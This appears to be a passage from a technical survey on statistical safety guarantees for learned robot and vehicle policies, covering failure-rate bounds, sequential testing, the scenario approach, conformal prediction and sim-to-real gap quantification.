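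Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe. On a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions, the monitor combined with a fixed intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and took only 0.43 milliseconds per step. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that monitors that do use a learned model and include its uncertainty were more accurate and more cautious than monitors without one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some verified properties can't be checked by any monitor. For example, a run can show which reading the sensor gave, but not what the car would have done after every other possible reading.

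### How much error can a policy tolerate?

An engineer can also start with the lowest acceptable return and calculate how wrong the model can be. In the lane example, the policy tolerates an error of 0.05 in $g$. If the three-state car must have a return of at least 3 from the middle of its lane under attack, $q$ can be as high as 0.289. The 100 trials were therefore more than enough, and about 42 would have been enough if a tenth of them had ended in the ditch.

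*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the sensor model for finite-memory policies in partially observable Markov decision processes. It finds the largest $\delta$ for which the return drops by no more than a stated amount when the probability of every sensor reading may shift by up to $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ allows every shift that a smaller one does, so the worst-case return can't rise as $\delta$ grows. The algorithm can therefore search for the largest $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. About 24 worst-case calculations determine it to within one ten-millionth.

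The tolerances on standard test problems vary enormously.

| Problem | $\delta$ for a 5% loss | $\delta$ for a 25% loss | $\delta$ for an 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen at two doors, one of which hides a tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Guess from its crying whether a baby is hungry | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| Choose which rocks a rover should sample | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 |

In the tiger problem, an error of a third of a percentage point in the sensor probabilities can reduce the return by 5%. The rover loses at most 35% of its return however bad its sensor is. If the permitted loss is 5%, measuring a sensor's probabilities to within one percentage point is accurate enough for the rover but not for the tiger problem.

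The analysis can also distinguish between policies with similar normal error rates. In a factory example, one policy is designed for an inspection machine that is 99% accurate and another for one that is about 90% accurate. Each accepts roughly one defective part in 100 on its own machine, but the second policy tolerates much larger errors in its machine's assumed accuracy.

Kraske and colleagues consider both a fixed error and one that may vary with the policy's memory. For a small rover problem and a 10% loss, the tolerance was 0.108 for a fixed error and 0.101 for a varying one. The tolerance for varying errors is always safe for fixed ones too, and is much faster to calculate. The calculation took about half an hour on a problem with 16,385 states, while the method for fixed errors took more than three hours on one with 6,273.

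A tolerance covers only the kinds of error that its calculation allows. Kraske and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are correct and that any reading with zero probability in a state under the model is impossible in that state. The search would also work for errors in the transitions, because a larger set of possible dynamics can't raise the worst-case return either. But a tolerance for $g$ in the lane example wouldn't cover a patch of ice, because the calculation varies only the quantities in the model.

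## What do sampled rollouts guarantee, and about which environment?

Real test runs reflect effects that nobody has modeled, such as a patch of ice on the road. An engineer can therefore bound a policy's failure rate without a dynamics model by counting failures in test runs, much as Kumar and colleagues counted successes for their noisy policies. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but it again covers only new runs that arise in the same way as the test runs.

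### Counting failures

Statistical model checking applies this idea to an executable model of a system that involves chance. The engineer writes the requirement as a temporal property, a statement that is true or false of a whole run, such as "the car does not crash before it reaches the goal". She runs the closed loop $N$ times from randomly drawn starting conditions, checks the property on each run and counts the failures. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, each fails with the same unknown probability $p$, and the count follows a binomial distribution.

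The simplest case is a test without failures, like the 50 Pong runs whose actions all had certificates. If $p$ were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. So after 300 clean runs, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%. In general, a bound of $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

clean runs, which is about $3/\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence.

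| Bound on the failure rate | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.7 million |

Estimating a failure rate that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 takes more runs. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

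$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, show that 9,701 are enough with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. The difference is much larger for rare failures. Proving a failure rate below one in a million takes about 1.5 trillion failure-free runs with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with three million with Clopper–Pearson.

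The textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, gives no such guarantee. After 50 clean runs it has zero width and puts the failure rate at 0, although the valid upper bound is 5.8%. The textbook interval can also fail for returns. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, a run earns a very large reward with a probability of one in 1,000. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs never include the large reward. A valid interval for the average requires known limits on the return of a single run. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.

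### Neural policies on a racetrack

In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) apply the method to neural policies. Their test problem is Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons picks one of nine accelerations, which has no effect 20% of the time, as if the road were slippery. They estimated the probability of a crash from every cell of the map, with the car starting from rest, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to one estimate in 20 may be further off.

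They tested the network with the highest training return on each of three maps. On the smallest map the crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1, but on the other two they exceeded 0.5 over large areas. The training return was a poor guide to performance. On one map, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes raised the return slightly but left an area near the start from which the car reached the goal less than a quarter of the time.

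The method scaled well to large state spaces. On a finer version of one map, with almost 150 million states, it needed hardly more runs per cell than on the original. The quality of the policy had a larger effect on the number of runs. Policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always crash need few runs, and those in between need the most. Testing every cell of every map still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 processor hours.

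The method only has to query the network, so the network can have any architecture. But the method also needs a formal, executable model of the environment, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. Gros and colleagues' crash probabilities hold for Racetrack with 20% noise. When they raised the noise to 50%, the same network matched the best possible policy only near the goal line.

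### Stopping early

Sequential tests let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If a policy crashes in most of its first ten runs, for example, the tester doesn't need to run 290 more. The best-known sequential test is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and one of 3% is not. The tester keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by $0.03/0.01=3$, and each clean run multiplies it by $0.97/0.99$, about 0.98. She rejects the policy if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/20. Three failures in the first 17 runs are enough to reject, and 147 clean runs in a row are enough to accept. The probability of rejecting a policy with a 1% failure rate is at most 5%, as is the probability of accepting one with a 3% rate, for the same reason that the betting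 monitors described earlier rarely raise false alarms. A policy with a true rate of 1% needs about 300 runs on average, whereas a test of fixed length needs about 520. If the true rate lies between 1% and 3%, the test may accept or reject the policy.

The confidence calculation has to account for the stopping rule. Suppose a tester needs 299 clean runs in a row to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and she starts a new series whenever a run fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, each series has a 5% chance of being clean, so she has a 40% chance of reaching that false claim within ten series. Budde and colleagues found a subtler version of this error in software tools. Many recompute a confidence interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough, but its width depends on the same random results as the estimate. Of ten tools that choose the number of runs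 themselves, only two used a sound method by default.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) develops a sequential test for comparing two robot policies when every trial takes human effort. Two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained for longer, succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each on a two-armed robot. The three sequential tests compared in the paper would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy. The tests reached no verdict on two larger policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. A tester may then add trials if the test allowed for them in advance, but adding trials to an ordinary fixed-length test invalidates its error rate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential testing saved 25% to 35% of the evaluation effort, or roughly 500 to 700 simulations, and that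 giving partial credit for unfinished tasks can save more.

### Choosing a policy with the same runs

Engineers usually test many policies and keep the best, which invalidates the calculation in the same way as restarting a series of test runs after a failure. If 20 policies each fail in 1% of runs and each gets 299 independent test runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures in testing.

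The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of policies. With 20 policies, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 clean runs instead of 299. The correction is valid even if the policies' results are related because they all face the same starting positions and gusts of wind. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, includes a comparison with 20 policies and 200 samples. Two other corrections gave higher guaranteed scores, but only the exact Bonferroni correction kept its guarantee for a finite number of samples.

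The alternative is to choose with one set of runs and test with another. *CSPI-MT* (2024), a method for safely improving simple threshold policies, describes this as the general approach and uses simultaneous bounds to test several candidates on the second set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes a similar check for neural safety certificates, in which engineers run the closed loop after training from the states that the certificate marks as safe. Then $\varepsilon$ limits the share of violations over a fixed horizon, and $\beta$ limits the chance that an unrepresentative sample has made that limit wrong.

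An engineer who tunes a continuous quantity on all her runs is in effect choosing among infinitely many candidates, so neither the correction nor the split helps her. The scenario approach covers some of these cases.

### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi introduced the scenario approach in the 2000s, and Campi and Garatti proved its central theorem in 2008. An engineer draws $N$ independent cases, called scenarios, and finds the cheapest design that works in all of them. Let $V$ be the probability that this design fails in a new case, and let $d$ be the number of decision variables, the quantities she was free to adjust. If the optimization problem is convex and has a unique solution, then

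$$\mathbb{P}\{V>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Convex here means that if two designs work in a given case, any weighted average of them also works in that case, and that every local minimum of the cost is a global minimum.

Suppose the engineer records $N$ runs of a car and places a guard rail on each side of the lane, as close together as possible without any recorded run touching one. She chooses two rail positions, so $d=2$ and the sum has two terms, $(1-\varepsilon)^N + N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{N-1}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum drops below 0.05 at $N=473$. With 473 recorded runs, she can be 95% confident that a new run has less than a 1% chance of touching a rail.

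A test in which one run fails needs the same number of runs. In general, fitting $d$ variables takes as many runs as a test with $d-1$ failures. Fitting ten variables takes about 1,570 runs for the same guarantee.

The number of variables matters because it limits how many runs can determine the design. Here there are two such support runs, one that sets the left rail and one that sets the right, and deleting any of the others changes nothing. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) uses Helly's theorem to explain why a convex problem never has more support runs than variables. If a new run were mixed in with the 473 old ones, it would touch a rail only if it were one of the two support runs among all 474, which has a probability of at most $2/474$, or 0.42%. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the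 general form of this average bound, $d/(N+1)$ for $d$ variables and $N$ runs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to training a neural policy, because that problem isn't convex. Even if it were, a network with 10,000 weights would need about a million runs for a bound of 1%. Researchers therefore apply the scenario approach to smaller problems. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) samples a policy's trajectories to find a region from which the policy is unlikely to violate its safety constraints. In predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, each scenario can be one sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon (*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026).

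*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a controller and a certificate by any method, then adjusts a small part of the result with a linear program whose constraints come from sampled states. This scales better than the paper's other method, which proves the certificate's conditions over whole regions. But because it samples individual states rather than runs, it guarantees only that the conditions fail in at most a very small set of states. The stated probability of reaching the target safely follows only if the conditions hold in that set too. A run can pass through many states, and the sampling does not prevent it from entering that set.

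### Conformal prediction

Ma and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the errors of a learned model, but it can also bound the behaviour of whole runs directly. Each run is given a score, such as the car's largest offset. If a new run is exchangeable with 99 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest, whatever the distribution of offsets.

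Independent runs from one distribution are always exchangeable. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) relies on this to check that a neural controller reaches its target while avoiding unsafe states, using test runs with random starting states and random sequences of disturbances. The steps within one run usually aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on the last. Runs on a car whose brakes are wearing out aren't exchangeable either, nor, in an example from Vincent and colleagues, are tests that continue while the sun is setting. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run.

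The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, so coverage from her one set may be lower. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* reports that a threshold from 100 calibration runs has a 43.6% chance of covering less than 95% of new runs. Using the second-highest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-highest lowers this risk to 3.7%. In the paper's experiments, the stricter choice increased the volume of the final reachable set by 27% with 100 calibration runs and by 3% with 5,000.

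O'Sullivan and colleagues show that conformal prediction amounts to a scenario problem with one variable. The engineer discards the $r$ highest of the $N$ scores and picks the lowest threshold that none of the rest exceeds. The scenario theorem then gives the average probability that a new score exceeds the threshold as $(r+1)/(N+1)$, which is the conformal result. They also use conformal prediction to derive the scenario bound on the average failure rate.

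Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare both methods with the plain test on fresh runs.

| Method | What the engineer fixes first | What the runs supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test on fresh runs | The policy and the safe region | A bound on the failure rate |
| Conformal prediction | The policy and the permitted failure rate | The size of the region |
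| Scenario approach | The permitted failure rate and the form of the design | The design itself |

In the simplest case, a test without failures, a conformal threshold at the highest score, and a scenario problem with one variable all need 299 runs for a bound of 1% at 95% confidence.

Dietrich and colleagues also correct a mistake in earlier work, which used the observed number of failures to set the conformal error rate. That rate has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. The method can be repaired with a guarantee that holds for every possible number of failures at once. With 300 runs and no failures, the repaired conformal bound is 2.9%, while the plain test gives 1.0%.

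### The runs that the guarantee covers

All these bounds apply only to the distribution the runs were sampled from. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy for wiping up a spill under two sets of conditions. With a white towel and a short blue mug, as in its training data, it succeeded in 80% of 50 trials. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, it succeeded in 28%. If we treat the first 50 trials as independent, the success rate is above about 68% with 95% confidence, but only for the white towel and blue mug. Even for those conditions the bound is a little too high, because the 50 trials were ten initial set-ups repeated five times each, and repeating a set-up shows little about how the policy would do on a new one.

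An engineer can extend a bound to new conditions if she knows how often they occur. Suppose tests on dry roads put the failure rate below 1%, and one journey in 20 crosses ice, which the tests left out. Even if every journey on ice fails, the overall failure rate is at most $0.95\times1\%+5\%$, or just under 6%. But she can't get the one-in-20 figure from those tests.

Regions calibrated on sampled runs can fail under new conditions even within the tested range. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* describes an experiment on a linear system with five state variables. The calibration runs started at random points in a box and received random inputs from a fixed interval. Regions calibrated directly on the states contained 97.7% of new runs of the same kind, but only 11.3% of runs that started at a corner of the box and received a constant input from one end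 of the interval, chosen to drive the state as far away as possible. Those starting points and inputs were within the sampled ranges, but random draws hardly ever produce such a combination. Regions built from a fitted dynamics model, with calibration only for the model's errors, still contained all the runs, though they were about six times as large in volume.

An adversary looks for such combinations. In the lane example with $g=1.46$, a sensor error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step takes the car past the safety limit at step 40. If the error is instead 0.1 to the left or right at random, independently at each step, the car passes the limit within 40 steps only if all 40 errors point the same way, which happens about once in 550 billion runs. Three million random runs would almost certainly contain no failures, and it would be correct to conclude that random errors cause fewer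 than one failure in a million runs. But an adversary who chooses the errors makes the car fail every time. A guarantee that covers every attack within a budget needs an additional argument, such as the proof for policies that add noise to their own observations.

The time needed to collect runs also limits which environment they can come from. Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies with fewer than 50 real runs. Three million runs of 20 seconds each would take one car almost two years of non-stop driving. A simulator can do these runs in parallel, but applying the bound to real driving requires real runs to check or correct the simulated ones.

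## Does safety evidence from simulation hold for real robots and vehicles?

A simulator can run three million journeys in parallel, but the failure rate it produces applies to real journeys only if someone also limits the sim-to-real gap, the difference in behaviour between a simulator and the physical system it represents. Suppose the same policy runs in both, and the two distributions of trajectories are at most $\eta$ apart in total variation. This distance equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event, and a crash during the run is one such event. So

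$$p_{\text{real}} \;\le\; p_{\text{sim}}+\eta.$$

With a simulated failure rate of 0.001 and a gap of $\eta=0.02$ between simulation and reality, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.021. Almost all of it comes from the gap, so a billion more simulated runs without a failure would only lower it to about 0.02.

To guarantee even a gap of 0.02 over 200 steps, the side-by-side argument used earlier needs a very accurate simulator, with an error of at most about 0.0001 per step in its next-state probabilities.

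### Where the size of the gap comes from

Many methods require the user to supply $\eta$. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound a robot's failure rate and average cost from simulated runs, assuming the simulator represents the robot's random dynamics exactly. They then relax this assumption and prove that the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus $\alpha$, a limit on the gap between the real and simulated cost distributions. Bounding this gap is a weaker requirement than bounding the total variation between trajectories, because trajectories can differ in ways that don't affect the cost. But if the cost only records success or failure, $\alpha$ is just the difference between the real and simulated failure rates, which nobody knows without real runs.

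*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) also requires the user to specify the distance, and computes regions whose guarantees hold for every real distribution within that distance of the simulator's. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes a similar limit, and its example is a robot in a simulator and the same robot in a laboratory. According to *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ lowers a guaranteed probability $\beta$ to $\max(0,\beta-\epsilon)$.

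The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes a case where the distance between two trajectory distributions, estimated from data, is about 0.129. A gap of that size lowers a 95% guarantee to 82.1%, and even a perfect record in simulation couldn't guarantee more than 87.1%.

Such estimates are hard to make reliable because a trajectory can contain thousands of numbers, and no realistic number of runs is enough to estimate their joint distribution. Sorting the runs into a few categories makes estimation feasible, but it can underestimate the gap because it misses differences within each category. Total variation is also far too strict for robots with little randomness, as it was for deterministic policies.

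Rare failures make a simulator harder to validate, because engineers use simulation to avoid having to collect those failures in real runs. Suppose an engineer compares simulated and real runs by a single number per run, such as the closest approach to an obstacle. Estimating that number's real distribution to within 0.02 everywhere with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 real runs by a standard inequality. But without a simulator, 142 real runs with no failures would already put the failure rate below 0.021 with the same confidence. A fault that occurs in one real run in 10,000 and never in the simulator adds only 0.0001 to the gap between the real and simulated distributions, and 1,000 real runs have a 90% chance of missing it.

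Simulation can still be useful if one measurement of the gap between simulation and reality can be reused for many policies. The distance between whole trajectories can't be reused this way because it changes with the policy, but a bound on single-step error might be.

### Measuring the gap with paired runs

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the one-step error on a four-legged robot and on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech. For both they used the same model, which tracks only position and heading. They sent each robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its state a moment later with the model's prediction.

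The estimated gap is the largest mismatch in the sample. Estimating it this way is a scenario problem with one variable, so the guarantee depends only on the number of samples. For the wheeled robot, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, in a measure that mixes metres and radians. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of new mismatches drawn the same way will be no larger than that. For the four-legged robot, which had 100 samples, the figure is 97% at the same confidence.

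Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulated step. They adjusted the controllers until 300 simulated runs among random obstacles supported a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Without further tuning, the controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the real wheeled robot and all 10 on the real four-legged one.

Those hardware runs alone only put the failure rates below about 7% and 26%. Any tighter bound depends on the simulated part of the argument, which has two weaknesses. First, the 99.5% applies to a single step, and a run could last 200 steps. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 stayed within the gap would be only 37%, and raising it to 95% would take about 11,700 samples. Second, the simulation draws each disturbance independently, so it underestimates the effect of a fixed error such as a steady drift to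 the left. Akella and colleagues expect good performance on hardware but do not state it as a theorem.

The same three researchers compared whole runs in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They scored how well a four-legged robot followed a commanded speed, giving failures a negative score. They searched for the command with the lowest average score in simulation, then for the command at which the simulated and real scores differed most. The real robot's lowest average score is at least the lowest simulated average minus that largest difference.

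The robot passed in simulation, where its lowest score was 0.014. The gap between simulation and the real robot was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp, the largest of four locations. Subtracting the laboratory gap from the simulated score gives a lower bound of −0.091, so the method couldn't certify the robot there. The robot did fail in the laboratory, scoring −0.0454 in its worst run at top forward speed.

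Akella and colleagues attribute this to the battery, whose voltage drops as it discharges, leaving the motors without enough power to reach full speed. Outdoors, the failures came from slipping, and two of them were catastrophic. The robot would have been approved on simulation results alone, but the paired runs correctly prevented this. However, the researchers' bound applies to an average score and assumes that the score changes smoothly with the command.

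If a simulator is accurate in some states and poor in others, a single number bounding its error is too loose for the accurate ones. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces that number with a function that bounds the error over the whole state space with a stated probability.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

An engineer who wants only an average score can correct the simulator's bias without modelling its cause. Suppose a robot arm tries to pick up 60 objects, both in reality and in simulation. It scores 0.55 on average in reality and 0.65 in simulation, so the simulator is too generous by 0.10. If the arm then scores 0.62 on 700 further simulated objects, the corrected estimate is 0.52. In general,

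$$\hat{\mu}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j,$$

where $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated scores of the $n$ pairs, and $f'_j$ are the scores of the $N$ extra simulations. This is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine a few careful labels with many machine predictions.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine real robot trials with simulations in a method called SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then tested how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. With 60 trials run both on the robot and in simulation, plus 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score was 0.16 wide, compared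 with 0.187 for the 60 real trials alone. Matching that width without simulation would have taken over a third more real trials.

Adding more simulations eventually stops narrowing the interval because the 60 pairs limit how precisely anyone can estimate the simulator's bias. The variation in that bias from pair to pair matters more than its average size.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reach a similar estimate through an older technique, control variates, which scales the simulated scores before using them. With $n$ pairs and $k$ extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is

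$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.6 removes only 36% of the variance, while one of 0.9 removes 81%.

| Experiment | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, tomato policy on new objects (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, general-purpose policy, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.59 | Over 20% |
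| Arm, same policy, the three easier positions (Badithela and colleagues) | −0.05 | None |
| Car, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 0.995 | 83% (138 instead of 807) |
| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo and colleagues) | 0.07 | Almost none |

The car's simulator rebuilds scenes from recorded drives, so each simulated run starts from the real one it is paired with. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. Based on the variances they report, the gain is about 6%.

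The third row of the table shows a problem for safety work. With the hardest starting position excluded, the arm did well on nearly everything, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. As a policy improves, its real results vary less, leaving less for a simulator to predict.

When failures are rare, pairing real runs with simulated ones doesn't reduce the number of real runs needed. Suppose that in 60 pairs the real robot never fails when the simulated one succeeds. With 95% confidence, the chance of a real failure paired with a simulated success is then below 4.9%, so the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus 4.9 percentage points. But 60 real runs without a failure would bound the real failure rate at 4.9% without any simulator. Reducing the added term to 0.1 percentage points takes 2,995 such pairs, the same number of failure-free real runs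 needed to bound the failure rate at 0.1% directly.

The two methods' intervals also differ in reliability. SureSim's are valid for any number of trials if the scores are bounded and all the environments come from one distribution. The experiments met the second condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from an online repository rather than from the 120 real ones. If the repository objects are slightly easier, the estimate is too high by nearly the same amount. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the data and treat it as known. Badithela and colleagues tested this approach using one simulator in place of the real world and found that its intervals could miss the true average more often as simulations were added. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers only averages and that safety also requires looking at the tail of the distribution.

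### Why a good ranking does not bound a failure rate

Developers often need to know only which of several policies is best, and simulators are much better at that. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for policies trained on real data. The researchers matched the simulated arm's movements to recorded ones, used photographs of the real room as the background and copied real textures onto the objects. Across six policies on one robot, the correlation between real and simulated success rates averaged 0.924 over three tasks.

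These are the results for the task with the lowest correlation, 0.855, in which the robot moves one object next to another.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2-X | 73% | 78% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 63% | 44% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 58% | 35% |
| RT-1-X | 45% | 32% |
| Octo-Base | 35% | 4% |
| RT-1, start of training | 2% | 5% |

Li and colleagues also propose a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference among the wrongly ordered pairs that include that policy, then averages these differences over all the policies. A perfect ranking would give 0. Here the simulator ranks Octo-Base below the barely trained RT-1, although Octo-Base is 33 percentage points better in reality. That error counts once for each of the two policies, so the average over the six policies is $2\times0.333/6=0.111$.

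Neither correlation nor ranking accuracy limits the error in any single success rate. Rescaling all the simulated rates or adding a constant to them leaves the correlation unchanged. If three policies fail in 2%, 4% and 6% of real runs and in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is perfect, but every simulated failure rate is ten times too low. In a SIMPLER task where an arm puts an aubergine in a basket, the simulator ranked three policies correctly with a correlation of 0.990, but Octo-Base succeeded in 43% of simulated runs and 23% of real ones.

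Simulated success rates can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. In simulation, Octo-Base never picked up a drinks can when the robot arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the retouched versions. The policy was just as sensitive on the real robot, where its success rate fell from 29% to zero when the researchers wrapped the arm in gift paper. The simulator therefore revealed a real weakness, but nobody could have used it to predict the real success rate without knowing which colours to use.

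The correlation between simulated and real performance is least informative for the policies that matter most for safety. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that this correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. Successive versions of a driving system that almost never crashes are an extreme case.

A simulator can also learn its physics from video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the next images from a robot's four cameras, given its planned movements. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five familiar tasks, but it predicted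 lower success rates than the real ones.

The team also edited the first image to add new objects, distracting toys or a coloured tablecloth, then set up the same scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would lower success the most and toys the least, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. Runs lasted only eight seconds, and the generated video sometimes contained errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

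The most useful safety result came from looking for failures. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid while a pair of scissors was on the keyboard. The team reproduced both failures with real props. A hardware test can confirm such failures without a bound on the gap between simulation and reality. Good behavior in simulation is much weaker evidence, since nobody checks it on hardware unless something looks wrong.

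Simulated trials are useful partly because real ones can damage the robot. In SIMPLER's real trials, the operators stopped testing the barely trained RT-1 on opening and closing drawers after two attempts because they feared for the robot. In simulation, the same policy completed 14% of those tasks, and the success rate did not indicate the danger.

### Simulation and mileage for road vehicles

The car in the Sim2Val experiments had such a high correlation because driving companies have large archives of real scenes. But that correlation was for the average distance to the nearest vehicle, and near-collisions are harder to predict. Luo and colleagues also tested simulations in which the other cars followed fixed paths as a substitute for simulations in which they reacted, since fixed paths take less computation. For the share of cases at intersections with less than one second to a collision,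 the correlation was only about 0.43, even though both were simulations.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulation for crashes it can't stage. In 2021 it published a study that simulated 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, replacing the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But once the software drives differently from the person it replaces, the crash record no longer shows what the other driver would have done, so the simulation has to model that reaction.

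In February 2026 Waymo presented a learned world model, built on Google DeepMind's scene generator Genie 3, that produces camera and laser-scanner data for situations its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. Checking it poses the same problem as checking Veo, but the problem is worse because generated scenes are most useful when there is no similar real recording to pair them with.

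Real driving provides safety evidence that doesn't depend on a simulator. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This comparison does depend on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate.

Deaths are rarer, so it takes more miles to measure their rate. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 127 million miles are less than half of that, and they were driven by many versions of the software. The record of old versions applies to a new one only if the new one is at least as safe, and the developer uses simulation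 partly to show that it is.

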